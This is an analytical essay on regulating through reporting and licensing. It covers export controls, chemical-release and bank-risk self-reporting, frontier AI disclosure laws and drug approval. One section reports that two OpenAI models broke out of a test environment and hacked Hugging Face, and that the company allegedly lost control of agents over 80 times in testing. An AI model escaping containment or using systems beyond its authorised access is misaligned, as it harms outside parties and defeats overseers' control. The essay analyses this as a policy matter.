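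The controls have done badly at detecting who obtains powerful computers and how they use them. Licence applications give the bureau information only about exporters who apply. In 1997 a Sun Microsystems computer was found at a Chinese military research institute after a Hong Kong distributor had allegedly sold it without a licence, and China allowed no checks after delivery until 1998. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce Departments tried to establish which countries could use powerful computers for which weapons. It requested this information from the national security agencies, received few answers, and concluded that the government was not gathering such intelligence systematically. Officials were therefore choosing a limit without knowing what the countries they worried about could do with computers above or below it.

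Officials raised the MTOPS limit seven times in ten years, but they kept the formula behind it for more than a decade after a government-commissioned study found it a poor basis for control in 1995. The formula lasted that long partly because any replacement needed the agreement of the 40 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls. The bureau has changed the AI chip rules faster, acting largely alone, and rewrote their metric within a year of the A800's appearance. Sastry and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of which technologies to control. Instead, the bureau has usually revised the chip rules after a chip they didn't cover was already on sale, and the H20 was sold for more than a year before the government stopped it.

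## Firms reporting on themselves: chemical releases and bank risk models

The export bureau knew little about where powerful computers went, partly because the firms that knew had no duty to tell it. One remedy is to require firms to report on themselves. This costs the state little, but firms may gain by distorting the figures. Two older schemes, one for factories' toxic chemical releases and one for banks' risks, lasted long enough for researchers to compare firms' reports with what happened.

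### Publication as the penalty

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress passed a law that gave Americans a right to know about dangerous chemicals near their homes and created the Toxics Release Inventory. The inventory covered manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees. After a two-year phase-in, a plant had to report on a listed chemical if it made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The plant reported how many pounds it released into the air, water and land, and how many it sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then published the figures for each plant.

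The law set no limit on releases. The EPA could fine a plant for failing to report, but a plant that reported a huge release had fully complied. In Hood's terms, the state used authority to collect the figures and nodality to influence plants by publishing them. Any pressure to pollute less had to come from neighbours, journalists, investors or the companies' own managers, some of whom had never seen the totals before.

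Investors reacted when the data were first published in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) measured the reaction with an event study, which estimates how each company's shares usually move with the market and attributes any difference on the day of the news to the news itself. Across more than 400 listed companies, shares fell further than the market's movement would predict, and the average company lost $4.1 million in value that day. Newspapers were also more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution.

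A loss of $4.1 million is small for a listed company, and one day's share prices are noisy, but managers seem to have noticed. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the 40 companies whose shares fell most then cut their reported releases more than others in their industries.

By the EPA's count, reported releases fell about 43% in the first eleven years. Hiar (2012) reported that the total also fell 30% from 2001 to 2010, when the inventory covered 650 chemicals and almost 21,000 facilities.

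### How much of the fall was real

The EPA runs its own air monitors, so researchers could check some of these reports. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that the monitors measured. When plants reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always show similar drops in concentrations.

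They also looked at first digits. In many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Invented numbers tend not to follow it. If the monitor readings for a chemical showed this decline from 1 to 9, the plants' reports should have shown it too. The reports for lead and nitric acid, which the EPA regulates strictly, did not show it.

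Neither test proves that any particular plant lied. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from small workshops that did not have to report, and honest rounding can skew the first digits. But it is suspicious that the odd figures were for chemicals for which reporting a high number was most likely to bring trouble.

Much of the gap probably involved no dishonesty. The law let plants use whatever data they already had, or a reasonable estimate, and required no new measurements. An engineer could multiply the year's production by a standard emission rate, so switching to a lower rate would cut the reported release without changing the actual one.

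Reclassification had a similar effect. Thomas Natan and Catherine Miller audited plants that reported large changes in the 1990s, and traced some of the biggest decreases to plants that had begun to call their on-site recycling "in-process recovery", which they didn't have to report. A plant could also stop reporting a chemical by using slightly less of it than the threshold. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this could explain up to 40% of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts. The EPA's trend figures do exclude chemicals that joined or left the list. Otherwise they would show a large false drop when the agency removed sodium sulphate, a fairly harmless salt that made up more than half the weight plants reported for 1987, soon after that year.

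Some of the real fall in releases would have happened without publication, because Congress tightened the clean-air law in 1990 and an international treaty phased out several solvents that damage the ozone layer. Bui notes in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that the research on disclosure had consisted mainly of event studies. These can show that investors disliked the news, but not that factories changed because of it. Releases probably fell, though by a good deal less than 43%, and publication probably caused part of the fall, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from those of the other causes.

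Some figures in the inventory were also too high. ProPublica journalists found figures that pointed to very dangerous emissions but had led to no public outcry or enforcement, and then learned that the figures were false. Each year the EPA checks the figures and contacts the facilities with the largest releases, the largest changes and the highest risk scores. These checks can catch a misplaced decimal point, but they are unlikely to catch a figure that is 20% too low every year. Plants that didn't report at all were less of a problem. An enforcement drive in Minnesota found many of them, but they were mostly small polluters and hardly affected the totals.

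### From a default probability to a capital requirement

Under Basel II, a firm's own figures affected its costs much more directly. Banks fund their loans partly with shareholders' money, called capital. Capital absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to, but it costs banks more than borrowed money, so they generally want to hold less of it than regulators would like. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees on minimum standards that countries write into their own laws.

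The committee's first standard, in 1988, sorted assets into a few classes with fixed weights. A loan to a company had a weight of 100%, and banks needed capital equal to 8% of the weighted amount. A €100 million loan to a company therefore needed €8 million of capital, however likely the company was to default. Banks could increase their profits by lending to riskier companies, which paid more interest, without needing more capital.

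Basel II, which reached German banks in 2007, let banks with approved risk models use their own estimates instead. In the simpler version, the bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year and enters it into the regulator's formula.

Suppose a bank lends a company €100 million without collateral and puts the probability of default at 0.38%, the median in the German data. The formula first calculates the share of such borrowers that would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse, about 8.3%. Subtracting the 0.38% that the bank should expect anyway leaves about 7.9%. The formula assumes the bank loses 45% of each defaulted loan, which reduces the figure to 3.6%. Multiplying by 1.37 for the length of the loan and 1.06 as a general safety margin gives a capital requirement of 5.19%, or €5.19 million.

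If the true probability is 0.49%, the bank should hold €5.85 million. An estimate that is too low by about a tenth of a percentage point lets the bank hold €660,000 less capital against this loan. Over €10 billion of similar loans, the reduction would be €66 million, enough to support almost €1.3 billion of new lending at the same ratio of capital to loans. No one can tell from this loan alone that the estimate was wrong, because the borrower will probably repay in either case.

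### What German banks reported

Supervisors in Germany approved the models one portfolio at a time over several years, so a bank could have some loans under the new rules and others still under the old ones. It had to estimate default probabilities for both, but only the estimates under the new rules affected its capital requirement. Some companies also had loans of both kinds, from different banks. Two banks should give similar default probabilities for the same company in the same year, so if the estimates were consistently lower for loans under the new rules, the rules were probably the reason.

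Behn, Haselmann and Vig made this comparison in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), using the German central bank's records of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks, 45 used the new approach, but they accounted for about half the loans. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when the bank used them to set its capital. Yet the loans under the new rules defaulted slightly more often, at 2.1% to 3.0% a year compared with 1.9% to 2.6% for the others. Banks also charged more interest on them, an average of 8.8% compared with 7.9%, which suggests that some bank staff knew these loans weren't safer.

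The understatement was greatest among the loans that looked safest, where the formula rewards a small reduction most.

| Reported default probability | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, from reported figures | The same, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
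| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, if the formula had used actual default rates. The loans in the first row account for €24.4 billion of this.

The financial crisis doesn't explain the gap, because the same banks' estimates for loans under the old rules roughly matched or slightly overstated defaults in the same years. The gap could come from a winner's curse. The bank whose model is most optimistic about a company offers the best terms and wins its business, so estimates on new loans come out too low without anyone intending it. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out. But banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities for the same company, which fits the incentive to save capital better than it fits unintentional error.

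The bias was mostly in new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before. The banks did not cut their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new rules. Supervisors would have noticed such a cut. Behn and colleagues do not accuse anyone of fraud, and they think supervisors could easily have missed the pattern in new loans. Supervisors had hundreds of models to examine, one at a time, and they didn't see the interest rates on the loans.

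### Trading losses as a check

A bank's estimate of its trading risk is easier to check, because the actual gain or loss is known the next day. Banks report a figure called value at risk, the loss that their trading portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Under the Basel rules of the time, they multiplied this figure by the square root of ten to cover ten days, and then by three, to get the capital they needed. Supervisors counted exceptions, the days on which losses exceeded the reported figure. The multiplier of three increased if a bank had five or more exceptions in a year, and reached four at ten.

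This penalty was mild. A bank with a true value at risk of $30 million needs about $285 million of capital. If it reports $24 million instead, its requirement immediately falls by $57 million, to $228 million. If supervisors later impose the highest multiplier, the requirement rises to $304 million, which is $19 million more than if the bank had reported the true value. The bank would also face closer scrutiny. Underreporting may still seem worthwhile to a bank that is short of capital during a crisis.

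*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether banks behaved this way, using 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period, but 0.09 before the crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. When a bank began a quarter with capital one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in that quarter. Riskier trading wouldn't cause this in an honest bank, because the bank should report a higher risk figure, which losses should exceed no more often than before.

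The comparison allows for lasting differences between banks and for market turmoil that hit all of them in the same quarter. But the weakest banks might also have had the models that performed worst in the crisis. Begley and colleagues therefore also compared banks just above the five-exception line with banks just below it, since a bank already over the line has less to lose from another exception. Those just above had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter, but a bank with five exceptions may simply have a worse model than a bank with four. The link between low capital and exceptions held when they controlled for past exceptions, although the sample was small, at 16 banks.

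Banks could also weaken the check. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models against profits that included fees and commissions. This steady income offsets some trading losses, so fewer days count as exceptions.

### The banks' defence and the output floor

Banks defend internal models on the grounds that fixed weights are crude. They argue that a flat charge makes safe lending too expensive relative to risky lending, and that a bank that has lent to companies for decades knows more about them than a regulator can capture in a table. The German data give this some support. The models that supervisors had approved were better at ranking borrowers by default risk than those still waiting for approval, even though the approved models underestimated that risk overall.

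Lower capital requirements also let banks lend more. The banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others, which presumably helped their borrowers. Behn and colleagues don't weigh this against the thinner protection from losses. The benefit went to the largest banks, whose failure would do the most damage, because only they could afford the models.

The Basel Committee kept the models when it revised its rules in 2017, but it limited how far they could reduce a bank's required capital. It raised the minimum default probability a bank may use and introduced an output floor, which stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. Unsecured company loans need 8% capital under the standard weights, so a bank with only the loans in the first row of the table would have to hold €5.8 per €100 (72.5%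 of €8) instead of €1.9. That is close to the €6.1 that actual defaults implied.

The floor reduces what a bank can gain from a low estimate, but it does not make the estimate more accurate. It also brings back some of the old problem, because a bank at the floor saves no capital by choosing a slightly safer borrower. Supervisors have therefore assigned more people to examine the models. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review with more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff, and American supervisors keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks.

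Countries have adopted the floor slowly. European Union law phases it in from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030, and Britain set a start date of January 2027. In the United States, a 2010 law already prevents large banks from using models to go below the standard requirement. American regulators proposed a broader version of the 2017 rules in 2023 but withdrew it in March 2026 and issued three new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). CFi.CN (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reports that the new proposals would lower large banks' capital requirements by about 5%, whereas the 2023 version might have raised them by 20%. The Federal Reserve's board scheduled its vote on the final rules for 10 December 2026, according to Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026).

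### When outsiders can check

Outsiders can check a plant's report of its lead releases by measuring the air nearby. A bank's estimate of default probability is harder to check because nobody can observe the probability itself. Among 1,000 borrowers, an annual probability of 0.38% means about four defaults a year and 0.49% means about five, but the number can easily vary by two from chance alone. A supervisor would need more than 12,000 such borrowers to be reasonably sure which figure was right, even if defaults were independent, which they aren't. AI developers' reports on their own models contain both kinds of figure, since outsiders can count chips but can't easily check a company's estimate of how dangerous its model is.

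The two schemes also differed in how much a firm gained by understating its figures. A chemical company that understated its releases avoided some embarrassment and perhaps a small fall in its share price, but a bank that understated its risk needed less capital the same day. The gain from understating seems to matter within each scheme too. The chemical reports looked least reliable for strictly regulated substances, and trading figures that had held up in calm years failed when banks were short of capital. The trading figures were easy to check, so checking evidently isn't enough if the penalty comes late and costs little more than honest reporting would have.

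The inventory probably got some plants to release less. Basel II got banks to lend more to borrowers who looked safe, as its designers wanted, but the banks held much less capital against those loans than the designers intended. The inventory was the clearer success as a source of information, because before it nobody had a national record of toxic releases by plant, and even rough figures helped the EPA and local residents see which plants to look into. Bank supervisors received far more detailed data, which helped them tell riskier borrowers from safer ones but misled them about how much capital the banks needed in total.

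Both schemes adapted slowly. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland describe how the EPA extended the inventory to more heavily polluting industries in 1998, including metal mining and electricity generation, and published those industries' first figures in 2000. They accounted for about two-thirds of all the releases reported for 1998, so for its first decade the inventory had missed most of what it now covers. The Basel Committee took ten years from the start of Basel II to agree on the output floor, which won't apply in full in Europe until 2030, although in Germany the bias had appeared in loans from the first year.

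## Reporting duties for frontier AI developers

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to require reports from American AI developers. The Act, passed in 1950, lets the President direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. Any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it would protect the model from theft, and how the model did in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

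*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a comparison of AI rules in five jurisdictions, classifies President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as regulation rather than a statement of policy because its reporting duty was binding. But the maximum penalty under the Defense Production Act of 1950 was a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, and a later president could revoke the order without Congress. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which it expected to apply to no more than 15 companies. The department hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The reports were confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they affected any decisions.

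### California, New York and the European Union

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill, and convened a group of researchers to suggest an alternative. The group set out principles for lawmakers in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and in September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a law based on those principles. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI.

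New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law and delayed its start until 2027. Illinois has since enacted a similar law. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce those duties during the first year.

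| Feature | 2023 executive order | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above the threshold; owners of very large clusters | Developers above the threshold, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Two tiers, much like California's | All providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable |
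| Threshold (training operations) | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | About 10^23 for basic duties, 10^25 for extra ones |
| What companies report | Training runs, security, safety tests | Safety framework, a report on each new model, incidents, risks from internal use | Safety framework, disclosures to the state, incidents | Technical documents, summary of training data, risk assessments, incidents |
| To whom | Commerce Department | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office, customers and the public |
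| Deadline for incidents | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Staff who work on the gravest risks | No new protection; general labour law applies | EU whistleblower directive |
| Maximum fine | $10,000, plus a year in prison | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
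| In force | October 2023 to January 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |
| Staff who read the reports | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 36 in the evaluation unit |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do about that risk. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists the other main duties. The company must review the framework every year, publish any changes within 30 days, and publish a report with each new frontier model. It must not lie about catastrophic risks or its own compliance. Every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The law doesn't set a safety standard, but the company must follow its own framework, so California mostly enforces promises that companies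 write themselves.

The European duties are broader than California's, and the fines are much larger. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, while one Californian violation would cost it at most $1 million. The Act is vague about how to manage the most serious risks, so the Commission had experts draft a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused.

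### Frameworks, incidents and requests

The most visible products of these laws are safety frameworks, which most large developers had already promised to publish at a 2024 summit in Seoul. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%. The scores measure the quality of the frameworks before SB 53 took effect, and a company could score 8% and still comply with the law.

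The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores what developers disclose about their data, computing, risks and users. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, just as the first duties began. Some of that drop came from harder questions and a different mix of companies, so it doesn't prove that developers became more secretive. But there is no sign in the scores that the European duties made developers more open in the first few months.

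The public does not know how many incidents companies have reported to California, because SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Even a complete set of reports might contain little detail. The law requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model (CounselStack).

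The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By early December, neither the Commission nor California had announced a fine under these laws.

### The hack that nobody had to report

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. People who argued for incident reporting had this sort of event in mind, but California officials said it fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

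The reason is the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape its controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody can meet none of these criteria, even if it reveals a great deal about what the model might do next. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, defined incidents more broadly. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in ways no user had asked for and this demonstrably raised the risk of serious harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who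 wrote both bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

European officials were no better informed. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. The code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cyberattack involving their models. However, the Commission did not gain its enforcement powers until 2 August, and it is unclear how far the deadline covers models still in testing.

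California then used powers much older than SB 53. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, later subpoenaed OpenAI, and on 16 November sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and told the affected organisations. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

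The figure of 80 came from an investigation by lawyers. If it is accurate, it is probably the most useful information California has obtained about loss of control. The law meant to produce such information required a report only after a much worse incident.

### Who can check a safety report

All these governments can require reports, but the reports' usefulness depends mostly on how each government organises the work of handling them, which varies a good deal. California sends its reports to an office that usually deals with wildfires and earthquakes. That office is a sensible recipient for reports of emergencies, since it would have to coordinate the response, but less so for quarterly summaries of how a model behaved inside a company. New York chose its financial regulator, which already examines banks and insurers and receives reports of cyberattacks on them within 72 hours. Its examiners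 know how to question a company's account of its own risks, though they may have to learn how AI models are trained.

The EU has the strongest legal powers of the three. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly, order changes and take the model off the market. The evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had counted more than 30 models above the 10^25 threshold by June 2025, so the unit would have about one person per model even if companies had released none since. The European Central Bank's review of bank risk models had around 100 staff, and those models change far less often.

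California has looked outside government for expertise. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state certify private organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither law requires developers to hire these assessors or auditors, and that the register doesn't start until 2029. An earlier draft of SB 53 required outside audits, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote.

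After the hack, Newsom ordered his agencies to recommend stronger measures. Their report proposes state-set safety standards, independent testing throughout development, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown (summarised in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The testing would supply much of the capacity that California lacks, but it would matter who pays the testers, since those who depend on a developer for their next contract have a reason to be lenient. The state would also still need some experts of its own to judge whether the testers were competent.

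Employees can partly make up for a lack of government experts, because they know which reported figures are wrong without having to test anything. SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed this group to employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that a model had escaped its test environment might not qualify, although general employment law gives some protection. The EU offers a confidential reporting channel to anyone who works with a provider, and separate complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on a model.

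### Does 10^26 still pick out the right models?

Each of these laws uses training compute to determine which models it targets. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. DeepSeek's V3, for example, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, although V3 was one of the best open models in the world when it came out in December 2024.

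Better algorithms will produce more such cases. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The estimate is rough, but if that rate has held since October 2023, performance that required 10^26 operations then would require less than 4 × 10^24 by December 2026.

Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one, lowers the total further. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, even if much of its ability comes from a teacher that took a hundred times as many to train. The Commission's guidelines also count the computing used to generate training data. If a teacher with a trillion parameters generates a trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, that adds 2 × 10^24, which still leaves the total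 well below 10^25. New York's original bill tried to address this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

The threshold also leaves out the computation a model uses for reasoning at run time, because this doesn't count as training. A model can often solve harder problems if it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and a 100,000-token answer needs about a hundred times as much computation as a 1,000-token one. SB 53 does count the later rounds of training that teach a model to reason well, which closes part of the gap.

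These faults matter less if the threshold only has to identify which companies to regulate. Once SB 53 covers a developer, its framework and incident reports can reveal problems that a count of operations would not. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper argues for regulating large developers as businesses, as governments often do in finance, rather than tying the rules to particular models. California's $500 million revenue test is a step towards this approach. Such a test would miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, as might any rule meant to exempt small companies.

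The EU can adjust its rules more easily than California can. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament, and Third Way notes that it can also designate individual models below the threshold based on their capabilities. But officials have to know that such a model is dangerous before the law requires anyone to tell them. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

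The compute threshold has not failed so far. OpenAI was plainly a large frontier developer under SB 53, but the law's threshold for harm excluded the hack.

### Paper compliance, trade secrets and small firms

The critics' most convincing complaint is that a company can satisfy these laws on paper. Because SB 53 binds a developer to its own framework, a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards its framework required for a model with that level of hacking ability. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A company's lawyers could easily conclude from this dispute that its next framework should promise less.

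Trade secrets create a second difficulty. A developer may remove them from what it publishes, along with details that could endanger security, as long as it describes what it left out and keeps the full version. Some redaction is necessary, since publishing how a model could help make a weapon would be dangerous. But confidentiality also removes the public pressure that chemical plants faced. Confidential reports are useful only if the government can act on them, and here again it has too few people who can interpret them.

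The burden on small firms is a weaker objection to the American laws than to the European one. At the speeds of recent chips, a training run that reaches the American threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour, so a small company is unlikely to reach it by accident. The EU's basic duties start at about a thousandth of that computation, so a run costing around $140,000 can trigger them, although they are much lighter.

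Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute raised a different objection before Congress in 2025. He argued that companies selling nationwide have to follow the strictest state's rules, so a few large states end up setting national policy. This has been less of a burden for frontier developers than Thierer feared, because New York copied so much of California's law. The federal government still opposes state regulation of frontier AI, and some bills in Congress would override parts of that regulation.

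Defenders see these laws as a way to learn enough to write better ones. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which acting early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed. Disclosure is a way to gather evidence in the meantime. AEI usually favours light regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology.

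A written record is also useful to people outside the regulator. A court can compare what a company promised with what it did, an insurer can ask for the same documents before selling cover, and an employee can point to a specific commitment rather than a general worry. The suit against OpenAI is some evidence that courts can use the record this way. Part of Bonta's case is that the company assured the public it had strong safeguards while flouting its own policies, and that argument depends on the policies being published. However, Bonta is relying on consumer law that existed long before SB 53. There is less evidence for the uses by insurers and employees.

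### Changes since the laws took effect

The laws have probably changed developers' behavior only slightly. The largest developers had already published frameworks, so the main difference is that abandoning one now carries some legal risk. OpenAI did much more after the Hugging Face hack, including setting up a scheme for disclosing similar incidents, but it was facing bad publicity and, soon afterward, an investigation. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The request may be sincere, but a stricter law would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

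The reporting duties were a poor source of information in their first important case. The confidential summaries of internal risks might have been more useful because they cover models the public never sees, but no official has yet described a decision that depended on one. The European requests for information could work better because the AI Office can then test the model.

How quickly a government can revise reporting duties depends on what it has to change. The AI Office can send new questions at any time, and New York's new office can write rules without going back to the legislature. California needs a new bill to widen SB 53's definition of an incident. Newsom's agencies produced their recommendations four months after the hack, which is fast for a state government, but California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass. A bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January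 2028, eighteen months after the hack, unless legislators passed it as an urgency measure, which takes a two-thirds vote.

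## Approval before sale: medicines in the United States and generative AI in China

Under California's SB 53, a developer can publish an alarming report about a model and release the model the same day. Licensing requires the seller to convince officials with evidence before selling. Officials may still know much less than the company does, but the company earns nothing from the product until they are convinced, so it has a strong reason to inform them.

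The United States has regulated new medicines this way since 1938. China has applied a lighter version to public AI services since August 2023.

### How the burden of proof moved to the seller

Under the first federal drug law, passed in 1906, companies could sell a medicine without telling the government anything about it. To remove a medicine from the market, officials had to prove in court that its label was false, and after 1912 they also had to prove that the seller meant to deceive. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes the case of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that a former shirt salesman promoted for diabetes. The government showed the jury the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury sided with the salesman.

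In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a chemical relative of antifreeze, and 107 people died, many of them children. The 1938 law that followed required manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug was safe before selling it. If the agency didn't act within a set time, the application succeeded automatically, so an overworked office could let a drug through by falling behind. Companies submitted over 6,000 applications in the first nine years, according to FDA's *Part III Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*, or about 13 a week.

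Congress changed that default in 1962, after thalidomide, a German sleeping pill, had caused malformations in thousands of babies in Western Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept it off the American market. Under the new law, a drug could no longer go on sale just because the agency had not objected; the agency had to approve it explicitly. The law also required well-controlled studies showing that a drug worked, and it tightened the rules for testing drugs on people, because the American licensee had already given doctors more than two million thalidomide tablets as experimental supplies.

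The FDA then applied the new standard to drugs it had approved since 1938. By 1984 it had ruled on most of about 3,400 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of these for years, which is strong evidence that a market can fail to reveal whether a product works, even when trained professionals choose it.

### From animal tests to the pharmacy

A company must now get permission before it tests a drug on people. It sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan, and the agency has 30 days to object. The FDA can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, the risk to volunteers is unreasonable. A local board of scientists and lay people must also approve the trial.

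FDA's *Step 3* gives the typical size and length of each trial phase and the share of drugs that move to the next phase. The approval rates in the table come from FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* and cover applications filed in the 2024 fiscal year.

| Stage | Main purpose | People | Time | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Find a tolerable dose and common side effects | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
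| Phase 2 | Get early evidence on effectiveness and more on side effects | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | Test whether the drug benefits patients | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |
| FDA review | Weigh benefits against risks | – | Goal of 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs | 68% (standard) or 76% (priority) in the first round |

Together, the three trial rates imply that only 6% or 7% of drugs get from the first human test to an application. An industry study covering 2011 to 2020 put the chance of reaching approval at about 8%. By either estimate, most drugs that fail do so before the FDA rules on them. The law requires companies to run experiments, and companies drop most of their own candidates because of the results.

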